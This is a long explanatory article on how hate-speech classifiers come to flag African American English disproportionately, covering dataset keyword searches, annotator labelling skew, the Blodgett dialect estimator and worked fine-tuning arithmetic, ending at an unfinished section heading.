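# Racial Bias in Hate-Speech Training Data and Its Mitigation When Language Models Are Fine-Tuned

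## What hate-speech classifiers do and how dialect stands in for race

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, abusive or offensive. Social media companies use classifiers because human moderators cannot read every post. To build one, engineers collect thousands of posts, pay people to label them, and adjust the program until its output matches the labels.

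Researchers have found that these classifiers flag posts in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, more often than comparable posts in the English of mostly white neighbourhoods. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested two sentences on Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Alphabet's unit Jigsaw. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE the second sentence means the same as the first, and speakers don't hear it as an insult.

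### From post to flag

Many current classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the word pieces at random, and trained the network to predict the hidden pieces from the words on both sides. The trained network turns a sentence into numbers that reflect how its words are normally used together, but it does not yet have an output for "hateful".

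Now send "I saw his ass yesterday" through a classifier built on BERT. The software first cuts the sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification marker in front. Each piece becomes a list of numbers, a vector, and twelve layers of computation (in the smaller version of BERT) update every vector in light of all the others. The marker's final vector, 768 numbers long, serves as a summary of the sentence. An output layer turns that summary into one score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

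p(class k) = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

Suppose a classifier gives a post scores of 0 for hate, 2 for offensive and 1 for neither. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Someone at the platform has chosen a threshold for flagging posts. The two toxic classes have a combined probability of 0.76, so the post is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but stays up if it is 0.8.

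Some of the older classifiers in the early bias studies were logistic regressions over word counts, and Sap and colleagues used a recurrent network, but all of them output class probabilities. Small encoders have also remained in use since large language models arrived, and their speed and lower cost matter a lot to a platform that checks every post. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts a specialised model's response time at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model. The large model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

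### Fine-tuning and the loss

Fine-tuning turns a general encoder into a hate-speech classifier. Engineers add an output layer, run labelled posts through the network, and measure how wrong each answer is, usually with cross-entropy loss. For a single post, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, meaning the one the annotators chose.

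If the annotators marked the example post "offensive", the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If they marked it "neither", the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.41. Training then shifts the scores to lower the loss. The push on each class's score equals the label (1 for the annotators' choice, 0 otherwise) minus the current probability. With the label "offensive", the push is +0.33 for "offensive" and −0.24 for "neither". With the label "neither", the pushes are −0.67 and +0.76. Moving the scores by those amounts would raise the probability of "offensive" to 0.77 in the first case and cut it to 0.36 in the second.

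Real training takes much smaller steps across the whole network. Devlin and colleagues update every parameter during fine-tuning, 110 million in the smaller BERT, and go through the labelled data three times in their main experiments. But the arithmetic is the same, and it does not depend on whether the label was fair. If annotators often mark harmless AAE as offensive, a classifier that does the same has a lower loss than one that does not.

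### What the labels mean

Three collections of tweets supply the labels in much of this research.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate words. Three or more crowdworkers then labelled each sampled tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The resulting Davidson dataset holds about 25,000 tweets. The majority label was offensive language for 76% of them and hate speech for only 5%.

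In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) combined roughly 70,000 randomly drawn tweets with 10,000 that had strongly negative wording and at least one offensive word. They collected five judgments on each tweet. Later studies use a version of the Founta dataset with about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

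In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched for tweets containing any of 17 terms and personally labelled 16,914 of the results: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. All of the racist tweets came from nine accounts. This collection is called the Waseem dataset, and some researchers merge it with a smaller second set by the same first author.

How a team finds its tweets affects whose language ends up in the dataset, but the three teams also defined what they were looking for differently. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They class rude language that falls short of this as offensive, and they told their coders that no single word, however ugly, makes a tweet hate speech. Waseem and Hovy count a tweet as offensive if it meets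 any of eleven criteria, the first of which is that it uses a sexist or racial slur. A friendly greeting that contains a slur is therefore offensive by Waseem and Hovy's criteria, but may not be hate speech by Davidson and colleagues' definition.

Annotators also struggle with these distinctions. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, including offensive, abusive, aggressive and cyberbullying, and gave workers written definitions of each. The workers mostly disagreed about which label fit the tweets they had already agreed were inappropriate. The team dropped cyberbullying, merged offensive and aggressive into "abusive", and kept "hateful" separate because its definition names a target group.

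The law also varies by country. The United States protects hate speech under the First Amendment, while Britain, Canada and France have laws against it. Platforms write their own policies. Because there is no shared definition, many researchers use the umbrella term "toxic" instead. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses it to cover hate speech, abuse, sexism, obscenity and more. Its borrowed definition is based on the effect on other people. Language is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that somebody would probably leave the discussion. The definition doesn't specify who that person is, which is most of the problem for dialect.

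### Counting the errors

Imagine a test on 2,000 posts, half in AAE and half in white-aligned English, with 200 truly toxic posts in each half.

| | AAE posts | White-aligned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 180 | 150 |
| Toxic, missed | 20 | 50 |
| Non-toxic, flagged | 160 | 20 |
| Non-toxic, let through | 640 | 780 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic posts that the classifier flags. It is 20% for AAE (160 of 800 posts) and 2.5% for white-aligned English (20 of 800). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic posts that the classifier misses. It is 10% for AAE and 25% for white-aligned English. Both differences favor people who write in white-aligned English, because their posts are less likely to be flagged whether or not they are toxic.

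F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged posts that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the result is low if either one is low. Over all 2,000 posts, the toxic class has a precision of 330/510, a recall of 330/400 and an F1 of 0.73. The non-toxic class has an F1 of 0.92. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.82. A paper that reported only macro F1, or only the overall accuracy of 87.5%, would not show that the classifier flags one group's harmless posts eight times as often as the other's.

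The flag-rate ratio is a cruder measure. The classifier flags 340 of the AAE posts and 170 of the white-aligned ones, so the ratio is 2. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) use this measure in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. It needs no toxicity labels on the test posts, but it assumes that toxic posts are about equally common in both groups.

### African American English

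In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise the speech of many of its African American students and take it into account in teaching them standard English. The Linguistic Society of America described the variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), but people online called it "lazy English" and worse, as the linguist John Rickford recounts in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*.

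The rules are easiest to see in the verbs. AAE uses a habitual "be" for things that happen regularly, so "I be tripping" describes a habit, not what the speaker is doing right now. "Gone" or "gon" marks the future, as in "then she gon be single", and "done" marks a finished action, as in "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak". Online spelling often follows the sounds of the dialect, so "they" becomes "dey" and "I don't" becomes "iont". Software handles these features poorly. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, suggest that one likely reason is that developers typically train language tools on traditional written sources, which differ greatly from dialect on social media.

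Some of the dialect's vocabulary causes more trouble for a toxicity classifier than its grammar does. Sap and colleagues note that communities have reclaimed words once used to disparage them, and that these words remain offensive when outsiders say them. The N-word is the obvious example. Davidson and colleagues observe that some African Americans use the form ending in "-a" in everyday talk online, while coders generally link the form ending in "-er" with hate speech. Whether the "-a" form is an insult depends on who is speaking to whom, and a classifier that receives only the text of a post lacks that information.

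### How the dialect estimator works

To test a classifier for dialect bias, researchers have to sort many tweets by dialect, and Twitter profiles do not normally give the author's race. Much of the research therefore relies on one model, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built from tweets and census data for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*.

They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or many hashtags, and tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the proportions of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block groups the tweets came from.

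A neighbourhood is not a dialect, of course, and people switch between ways of writing. So the second stage is a mixed-membership model, in which a single message can draw on several vocabularies. The model has four of these, one per census category, and each is simply a probability for every word. Fitting it means going through the tweets again and again and reassigning each word to one of the four, with a probability proportional to

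(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α·π_uk) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of vocabulary k. N_wk is the number of times this word is currently assigned to k, N_k is the total number of words assigned to k, V is the number of distinct words, and β is a small smoothing constant. The second fraction measures how well k suits this message and its author. N_m is the number of other words in the message, N_mk is how many of those are assigned to k, and π_uk is the neighbourhood proportion for the author. The constant α, which Blodgett and colleagues set at 10, sets how much weight the neighbourhood proportion gets.

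If an author's tweets come from areas that are 70% black and the message has no other words, the second fraction for the black-aligned vocabulary is 7/10. If the message has nine other words, all currently in the white-aligned vocabulary, the fraction drops to 7/19, or 0.37. A message's words can therefore outweigh its author's location, and the vocabularies become more distinct over 300 passes. Once they are fixed, the model calculates four shares for any new tweet from its words alone. Researchers treat the black-aligned share as the probability that the tweet is AAE, and usually count a tweet as AAE if that share is above 80%. The choice of cut-off affects the results.

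The model's black-aligned vocabulary largely matched earlier linguistic findings on AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had tied to AAE pronunciation, and all leaned towards that vocabulary except "brotha", which has passed into general use. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the tweets of heavily black-aligned users as in those of white-aligned ones, future "gone" about 14 times and completive "done" about 9 times. The Asian category did not work. It picked up Spanish and other foreign words, and its correlation with the census proportions was only 0.29.

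The model counts single words, so it doesn't measure grammar directly, and some of the words that raise a tweet's AAE score are respelled swear words. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the "-a" form of the N-word in about 2.25% of tweets by users with black-aligned language and 0.15% of tweets by users with white-aligned language. A tweet can therefore score as AAE partly because of the same word that annotators found offensive.

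### Why dialect is only a proxy for race

Not all African Americans speak AAE, many of those who speak it do so only in some settings, and some speakers are not African American. Blodgett and colleagues call their neighbourhood figures a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics, and their sample covers only people who had location sharing switched on in 2013.

Sap and colleagues checked the estimator against self-reported race, using 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants. The correlation between a tweet's AAE score and having an African American author was real but weak, at 0.21, perhaps because many tweets are only a few words long and contain no dialect.

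Studies that sort tweets with the estimator therefore measure how a classifier treats a way of writing. A Black author's tweets in white-aligned English go in the white-aligned group, and a white teenager's tweets quoting rap lyrics may go in the other. To measure how classifiers treat Black users themselves, researchers need authors who have stated their race. Such authors are scarce, and the survey had 374 African American participants.

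## How racial skew enters the training data

Training data can become skewed against AAE during collection or labelling. A search for tweets may find AAE mainly where it contains swear words or slurs, and workers may then label harmless AAE as offensive. Repairing a dataset requires knowing where the skew entered, because relabelling can't add ordinary AAE tweets that the search missed, and collecting more of them doesn't help if workers still mislabel them.

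### Searching for hate words

Garg and colleagues estimate that toxic tweets make up no more than 3% of Twitter, so a team that wanted 3,000 toxic examples from a random sample would have to label at least 100,000 tweets. Dataset builders therefore try to raise the proportion. Some search for words or topics they associate with abuse. The Davidson dataset, for example, came from a search that began with about 1,000 Hatebase terms. Others start from a random sample and add tweets that are likely to be toxic. This method, called boosted random sampling, produced the Founta dataset.

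A word search over-represents whichever group uses the words most. For example, the "-a" form of the N-word is 15 times as common in tweets by users with black-aligned language as in tweets by users with white-aligned language. If the first group wrote 5% of all tweets and the second group wrote the rest, 44% of the tweets returned by a search for that word would come from the first group. Those tweets would all contain a word that many annotators find offensive, and the search would miss almost 98% of the first group's tweets.

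Real datasets differ a lot in how much AAE they contain. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, ran the dialect estimator over four of them. They counted a tweet as AAE if the estimator gave it at least a 60% probability of being AAE, because the usual 80% threshold left too few tweets. Three of the datasets are introduced above. The fourth contains about 20,000 tweets that Jennifer Golbeck's team gathered using hashtags and phrases common in offensive tweets, and labelled as harassment or not.

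| Dataset | AAE tweets | Share of dataset | AAE tweets labelled toxic | Other tweets labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4,878 | about 20% | 98% | 80% |
| Founta | 1,265 | 1.4% | 84% | 26% |
| Golbeck | 92 | 0.5% | 50% | 24% |
| Waseem (racist and sexist tweets only) | 12 | 0.4% | – | – |

Three of the four teams searched for particular words or hashtags, yet only the Davidson dataset contains much AAE, so whether keyword searching over-collects the dialect depends on the keywords. Waseem and Hovy's 17 terms mostly brought in racist tweets about Muslims and sexist tweets about an Australian television show, according to critics whom Halevy and colleagues cite. Hatebase, by contrast, includes words that are common in casual AAE.

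The 20% figure needs some caution because the search terms can raise a tweet's AAE score. It also depends heavily on the cut-off. In the tenth of the Davidson dataset that Halevy and colleagues set aside for testing, 502 tweets count as AAE at a 60% cut-off, but only 74 do at 80%.

### How often annotators call AAE toxic

The gap in labels does not depend much on the cut-off, at least in the Davidson dataset. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, counted tweets as AAE at a probability of at least 80% and found that 97% of those in their test set had a toxic label. Halevy and colleagues found 98% in the whole dataset at a cut-off of 60%. The results differ more for the Founta dataset, with 71% in Xia and colleagues' test set and 84% in Halevy and colleagues' full count at the same cut-offs. Both figures are far above the 26% for other tweets.

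Whether the Davidson or the Founta dataset is more skewed depends on how one compares the rates. Annotators labeled AAE tweets toxic 1.2 times as often as other tweets in the Davidson dataset and 3.2 times as often in the Founta dataset. The Davidson ratio could not have been much higher, because the search had already filled that dataset with toxic tweets of every kind. Its skew is clearer in the harmless labels, which only 2% of its AAE tweets received, compared with 20% of the others. That leaves roughly 100 harmless AAE tweets in a collection of 25,000, so a classifier trained on it gets almost no examples of the dialect in ordinary use.

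In the Davidson dataset, the skew is in the "offensive" label. Annotators called 4% of the AAE tweets hate speech, slightly less than the 6% for other tweets. In the Founta dataset, annotators called 21% of AAE tweets hateful, compared with 4% of other tweets. The instructions may explain some of the difference between the datasets, since Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that no single word makes a tweet hate speech.

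Sap and colleagues measured the same pattern without any cut-off, by correlating each tweet's AAE probability with its label. A Pearson correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. With the harmless labels, it was −0.41 and −0.31 respectively. Correlations were weaker for "hate speech" in the Davidson data (−0.06) and "hateful" in the Founta data (0.14). Squaring r gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for, about 18% for "offensive" and 13% for "abusive", which is a lot given that dialect should have nothing to do with whether a tweet is offensive.

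These numbers don't prove that the annotators were wrong. If a search collects AAE tweets mainly when they contain insults, most of those tweets may deserve a toxic label. That explanation is less convincing for the Founta data, because most of its tweets were drawn at random, but the AAE tweets could still be concentrated in the part that the team boosted. To isolate the effect of annotation, researchers have to keep the tweets the same and change something about the annotators.

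### The priming experiment

Crowdworkers usually see only the text of a tweet, so they don't know who wrote it, who was meant to read it or what came before it. Sap and colleagues tested whether a hint about the author would change the labels.

They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, balanced by dialect, label and source, and posted them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers answered two questions about each tweet: whether it was offensive to them, and whether anyone could find it offensive. The possible answers were no, maybe and yes, which the researchers scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. There were three conditions, each with its own workers and five ratings per tweet:

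- Control workers saw the tweet without any extra information.
- Workers in the dialect condition also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a proxy for the author's race.
- Workers in the race condition had instructions to think about the author's likely racial background, which the researchers inferred from the dialect.

The answers for AAE tweets were as follows.

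| Question and condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you: control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you: dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Offensive to you: race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |
| Offensive to anyone: control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Offensive to anyone: dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone: race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |

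Both kinds of priming lowered the mean rating of "offensive to anyone" by a fifth, from 0.55 to 0.44. On "offensive to you", only race priming had a statistically significant effect. Since the tweets were the same in every condition, sampling cannot explain the difference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) concludes that part of the problem lies in annotation and not in the text. That seems right, and so does limiting the claim to part of the problem, since even with priming, workers answered "yes" to the second question almost a third of the time.

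Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a white worker who has just read that a tweet's author is probably Black may choose a milder answer out of caution, without understanding the tweet any better. About 75% of the workers were white, and earlier psychological research suggests that people who don't want to seem prejudiced hold back from using stereotypes.

The results only partly fit this objection. Workers worried about appearances would presumably be most careful when rating their own reactions, but dialect priming barely changed those ratings. It had a much larger effect on workers' guesses about other people's reactions, as one would expect if they were using the hint to work out how the tweet would sound to its intended readers. However, race priming did lower the ratings of workers' own reactions, from 0.33 to 0.25, as the objection predicts. The experiment cannot settle the question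 because it has no ratings from AAE speakers for comparison.

Giving annotators extra information about a post's author can also do harm. Garg and colleagues warn that it may trigger annotators' hidden biases or let a hostile annotator deliberately mislabel a minority's posts.

Halevy and colleagues checked labels more directly by reading 17 AAE tweets on which their own classifier disagreed with the annotators. They judged six of the labels wrong. Four were toxic labels on harmless tweets, such as "yall trash but cold", and a fifth was a toxic label on a threat that wasn't aimed at anyone. The sixth was a non-toxic label on a tweet that abused somebody over a mental-health condition. The sample is very small, and the researchers had an interest in finding their classifier right, but the examples show that the mistakes go beyond borderline slurs.

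### What annotators believe

If the same tweet can get different labels, it matters who does the labelling. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of how annotators' identities and beliefs relate to their ratings. In both, participants rated how offensive and how racist a post was. They also answered questions on seven attitudes, including belief in free speech for offensive views, attachment to tradition, insistence on correct English, and racist beliefs. The studies measured racist beliefs with an established questionnaire, which includes a question on whether discrimination against minorities is still a problem in the United States.

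In the first study, 641 participants each rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE, five with swear words and five with anti-Black content. Each post belonged to only one category, so the AAE posts had no swear words. Mechanical Turk workers tend to be white and liberal, so the team used a preliminary survey to find Black and conservative workers. Even so, the final group was 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

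The second study was closer to a normal labelling job. It used 571 posts, of which 270 were in AAE and 113 were anti-Black, and unlike in the first study, posts in either group could contain swear words or slurs. Each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers from a pool of 173. Because people rated different numbers of posts, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which allows for some raters being consistently harsher than others. Its coefficients, written β, are not on the same scale as the first study's correlations.

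| Study and annotator trait | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: offensive | AAE posts: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 posts (r): racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | none | 0.09 |
| 15 posts (r): conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 | none | 0.08* |
| 571 posts (β): racist beliefs | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.13* | none |
| 571 posts (β): conservative | none | none | 0.14 | 0.21 |

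"None" means no significant association, and an asterisk marks a result just short of significance.

Sap and colleagues report that annotators with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic. The evidence is strong for the first finding but much weaker for the second. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating AAE posts as racist was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In the 15-post study, no attitude was significantly linked to how offensive annotators found AAE posts.

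One reason may be that the first study removed the vocabulary that causes much of the skew. When the second study included it, conservative and traditionalist raters did find AAE posts more offensive. The largest association was for posts containing the "-a" form of the N-word, which conservatives rated as much more racist than others did (β = 0.465). In the first study, traditionalists also found posts with swear words more offensive (r = 0.25), although those posts had nothing to do with race or dialect.

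Neither study found a significant difference between white and Black annotators' ratings of AAE, although the researchers had expected white annotators to rate it more harshly. In the first study, the gap in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations (p > 0.1). That study had only about 83 Black participants and could easily have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely.

Who labels AAE probably still makes a difference. The team recruited annotators by race and politics, not by whether they speak the dialect. But the result suggests that hiring more Black crowdworkers would not by itself remove the skew.

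### How majority votes hide disagreement

Most dataset builders reduce several annotators' judgments to one label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority vote and nine discarded posts on which annotators disagreed. For 78 datasets, more than half of those surveyed, the builders did not report who their annotators were, so nobody can check whether any annotator knew AAE.

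A majority vote works badly when the people who understand a post are a minority of the workforce. Suppose one worker in eight knows AAE, and three random workers rate each tweet. Workers who know AAE will be the majority on only about 4% of the tweets. On the rest, at most one rater knows AAE, and if that rater judges a tweet harmless, the other two can outvote them. The final label won't show that the raters disagreed.

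*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines where annotators disagreed in HateXplain, a dataset with the labels hate, offensive and normal. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones. Disputes over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive made up 42.6% of all disagreement. The analysis does not separate posts by dialect, so it doesn't show how much of this involves AAE. But most of the AAE in the Davidson dataset is labeled offensive, and majority vote determined the labels in that dataset too.

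Researchers can study such differences only if a dataset keeps each person's rating. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus from Berkeley does this for about 50,000 comments, with roughly four annotators each. *Variationist* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring language data, uses the corpus to show that the link between the "-a" form of the N-word and a hate-speech label varies with the annotator's race. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses comments from the same corpus that target people of colour, and likewise treats the racial difference as a difference in which cues are associated with a high rating. Two groups could therefore give the same average score while reacting to different cues.

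### Asking people who know the dialect

In 2021, Halevy and colleagues called for a new dataset in which members of the community label the AAE tweets. Several recent studies have tried something similar on a small scale, although they differ in what people labeled.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, chose annotators by dialect as well as race, so they could compare speakers of African American English (AAE) with non-speakers, which *Annotators with Attitudes* could not do. Three African American AAE speakers and nine non-speakers rated emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them dense with AAE features. The non-speakers' ratings followed the dialect's profanity-based features significantly more closely than the speakers' ratings did. The speakers found more emotion in every category except disgust in the AAE-heavy tweets, where the non-speakers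 found more, so the speakers were not simply more lenient. The group was tiny, and four of the twelve annotators co-wrote the study. The labels also describe emotion, so the result applies to hate speech only by analogy.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used many more annotators, 828 in all, but a different kind of text. Its 6,822 posts are mostly machine-generated statements about minorities, some with an invented conversation around them, rather than posts in AAE. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than Black annotators to posts about Black people, but lower ratings than Asian annotators to posts about Asians. Correcting labels as if outsiders were always too strict would therefore hide some real abuse.

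The N-word is the hardest case. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six Black annotators whether a moderation system should report each of 100 posts containing the word as hate speech, first if the author was Black and then if the author was not. The annotators said fewer posts should be reported when they imagined a Black author. This partly answers the objection that annotators in the priming experiment may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, since Black annotators have less reason to worry about seeming prejudiced against Black people. It suggests that the author's identity helps determine what a post means, at least for this word. Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' answers for a non-Black author, with an average gap of 0.14, compared with 0.42 for a Black author.

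But agreement among the six annotators was low. Chance and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random. Alpha was 0.19 on whether a use was derogatory, 0.17 on whether to report a Black author, and −0.06 on whether to report an outsider. Alpha can be close to zero even if most answers match, when one answer is very common. In interviews, annotators from the study's three communities attributed some of the differences to their upbringing and experiences with slurs. The team recruited through networks for people who work in AI and says its results do not generalise.

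*Data Caricatures* (2025) found a similar pattern when annotators judged examples of African American language from the text used to train language models. They agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a passage, with a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.62. Kappa was only 0.19 on whether the passage was appropriate for training, and −0.02 on whether it was a stereotype. AAE speakers can therefore reliably recognise their dialect but still disagree about what is acceptable in it.

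More specific questions might recover some of the information that a single label loses. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked annotators whether they speak AAE, which region's variety they know best, and how familiar they are with it in writing. The annotators then checked tweets and their translations, and marked whether a tweet contains a word that may look toxic but isn't toxic in meaning. This lets them record a swear word without calling the tweet offensive. The study used the question to check a translation corpus, but it would also fit a hate-speech dataset.

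Recruiting annotators may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. Chance and colleagues paid $45 for rating 100 posts, with up to seven questions per post. At that rate, three ratings for each of 25,000 tweets would cost about $34,000 and take 750 sittings of 100 tweets each. The team kept its call for volunteers open for about six months and drew 54 people across three communities. It invited eleven of them to rate the N-word posts, and six finished.

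## How classifiers learn the skew

A classifier trains on posts and their final labels, with no information about how a search found a post or why an annotator called it offensive. If a word appears mostly in posts labelled toxic, the classifier can lower its training loss by treating the word as evidence of toxicity, even if the word is harmless.

### A toy example

Take the word "finna", which means "about to" in AAE, and an invented dataset of 1,000 posts. The word appears in 100 of them, and annotators labelled 90 of those toxic. They also labelled 225 of the other 900 posts toxic, or 25%. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up a starting value and a weight for each word in the post. It then turns the total, z, into a probability that the post is toxic:

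p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

All the weights start at zero, so every post starts with a 0.5 probability of being toxic. As in fine-tuning, the push on the score is the label minus the current probability, and it applies to the weight of every word in the post. The 90 toxic posts containing "finna" each push its weight up by 0.5 and the 10 harmless ones each push it down by 0.5, for a total of +40. The weight keeps rising until the pushes cancel out at a probability of 0.9, when the 90 toxic posts each push up by 0.1 and the 10 harmless ones each push down by 0.9. For posts without "finna", the pushes cancel out at 0.25.

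A probability of 0.25 corresponds to a score of −1.10, and 0.9 to a score of 2.20, so the weight of "finna" is the difference, 3.30. If the other words have no weight, the classifier gives "I'm about to go to the store" a 25% probability of being toxic and "I'm finna go to the store" a 90% probability.

Now suppose the search found those 100 posts through a swear word that appears in all of them and in no others. "Finna" and the swear word get the same updates in training, so they split the weight, with 1.65 each. The sentence about the store has no swear word, but the classifier still gives it a 63% probability of being toxic. This can happen even if every label is correct, because the search alone links the dialect word to toxicity.

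Adding ordinary AAE posts to the training data can break the link between "finna" and toxicity. Suppose engineers add 100 posts that contain "finna" without the swear word, and annotators label 25 of them toxic, the same share as for other posts. The weight of "finna" then falls to zero, and the swear word's weight rises to 3.30. But if annotators label 60 of the new posts toxic because the dialect sounds rude to them, "finna" keeps a weight of 1.50, and the classifier gives the sentence about the store a 60% probability of being toxic. The Davidson dataset has only about 100 harmless AAE tweets, which do little to correct such links.

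BERT doesn't have a single weight for each word, but training adjusts its parameters in the same way. Its vectors also reflect context and word order, so it could learn to link subtler features of a dialect with toxicity.

Sap and colleagues looked for such links in real data by training logistic regressions on the Davidson and Founta datasets and plotting each word's weight against its AAE probability. In the Founta classifier, the words with the highest weights for "hateful" were the singular and plural of the "-a" form of the N-word, both strongly associated with AAE. Without tweets containing those words, the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The other correlations did not depend on any single word. The Davidson classifier had negative weights for "charlie", "bird" and "yankees". These words are on the Hatebase list but have harmless main meanings,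 so the search presumably brought in many harmless tweets that contained them.

### Classifiers trained on five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested how far this skew carries over to new tweets. They trained a separate logistic regression on each of five datasets: Davidson, Founta, Golbeck, Waseem, and a smaller second set by Waseem, which feminist and anti-racism activists labelled. The inputs were phrases of one to three words. They avoided pretrained word vectors because those can have their own biases.

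For the test, they used the dialect estimator to find users whose tweets averaged at least 80% black-aligned or 80% white-aligned language. This gave them 1.1 million black-aligned tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned ones. They then used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each collection and averaging the share of tweets that each classifier put in each class. With this many tweets, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the size of the ratios matters more.

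The table gives the main results. The last two columns come from a second experiment, which used only tweets containing the "-a" form of the N-word or the B-word, a sexist insult that people also use casually.

| Training data and class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio, N-word tweets | Ratio, B-word tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
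| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Waseem: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.505 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Waseem, second set: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

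Across all tweets, the only clear reversal of the skew is for racism in the Waseem dataset, where the classifier flagged black-aligned tweets about half as often as white-aligned ones. But it flagged very few tweets as racist. Most of the racist tweets in its training data were anti-Muslim, and the two spellings of the N-word appear in only a handful of tweets in the two Waseem datasets. The classifier trained on the activists' labels was still skewed, flagging black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

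Skewed labels can't be the only reason for these ratios. The Founta classifier also put black-aligned tweets in the spam class 1.85 times as often, although Sap and colleagues found that spam labels in that dataset are slightly less common on AAE tweets (r = −0.10).

### The objection that the groups use different words

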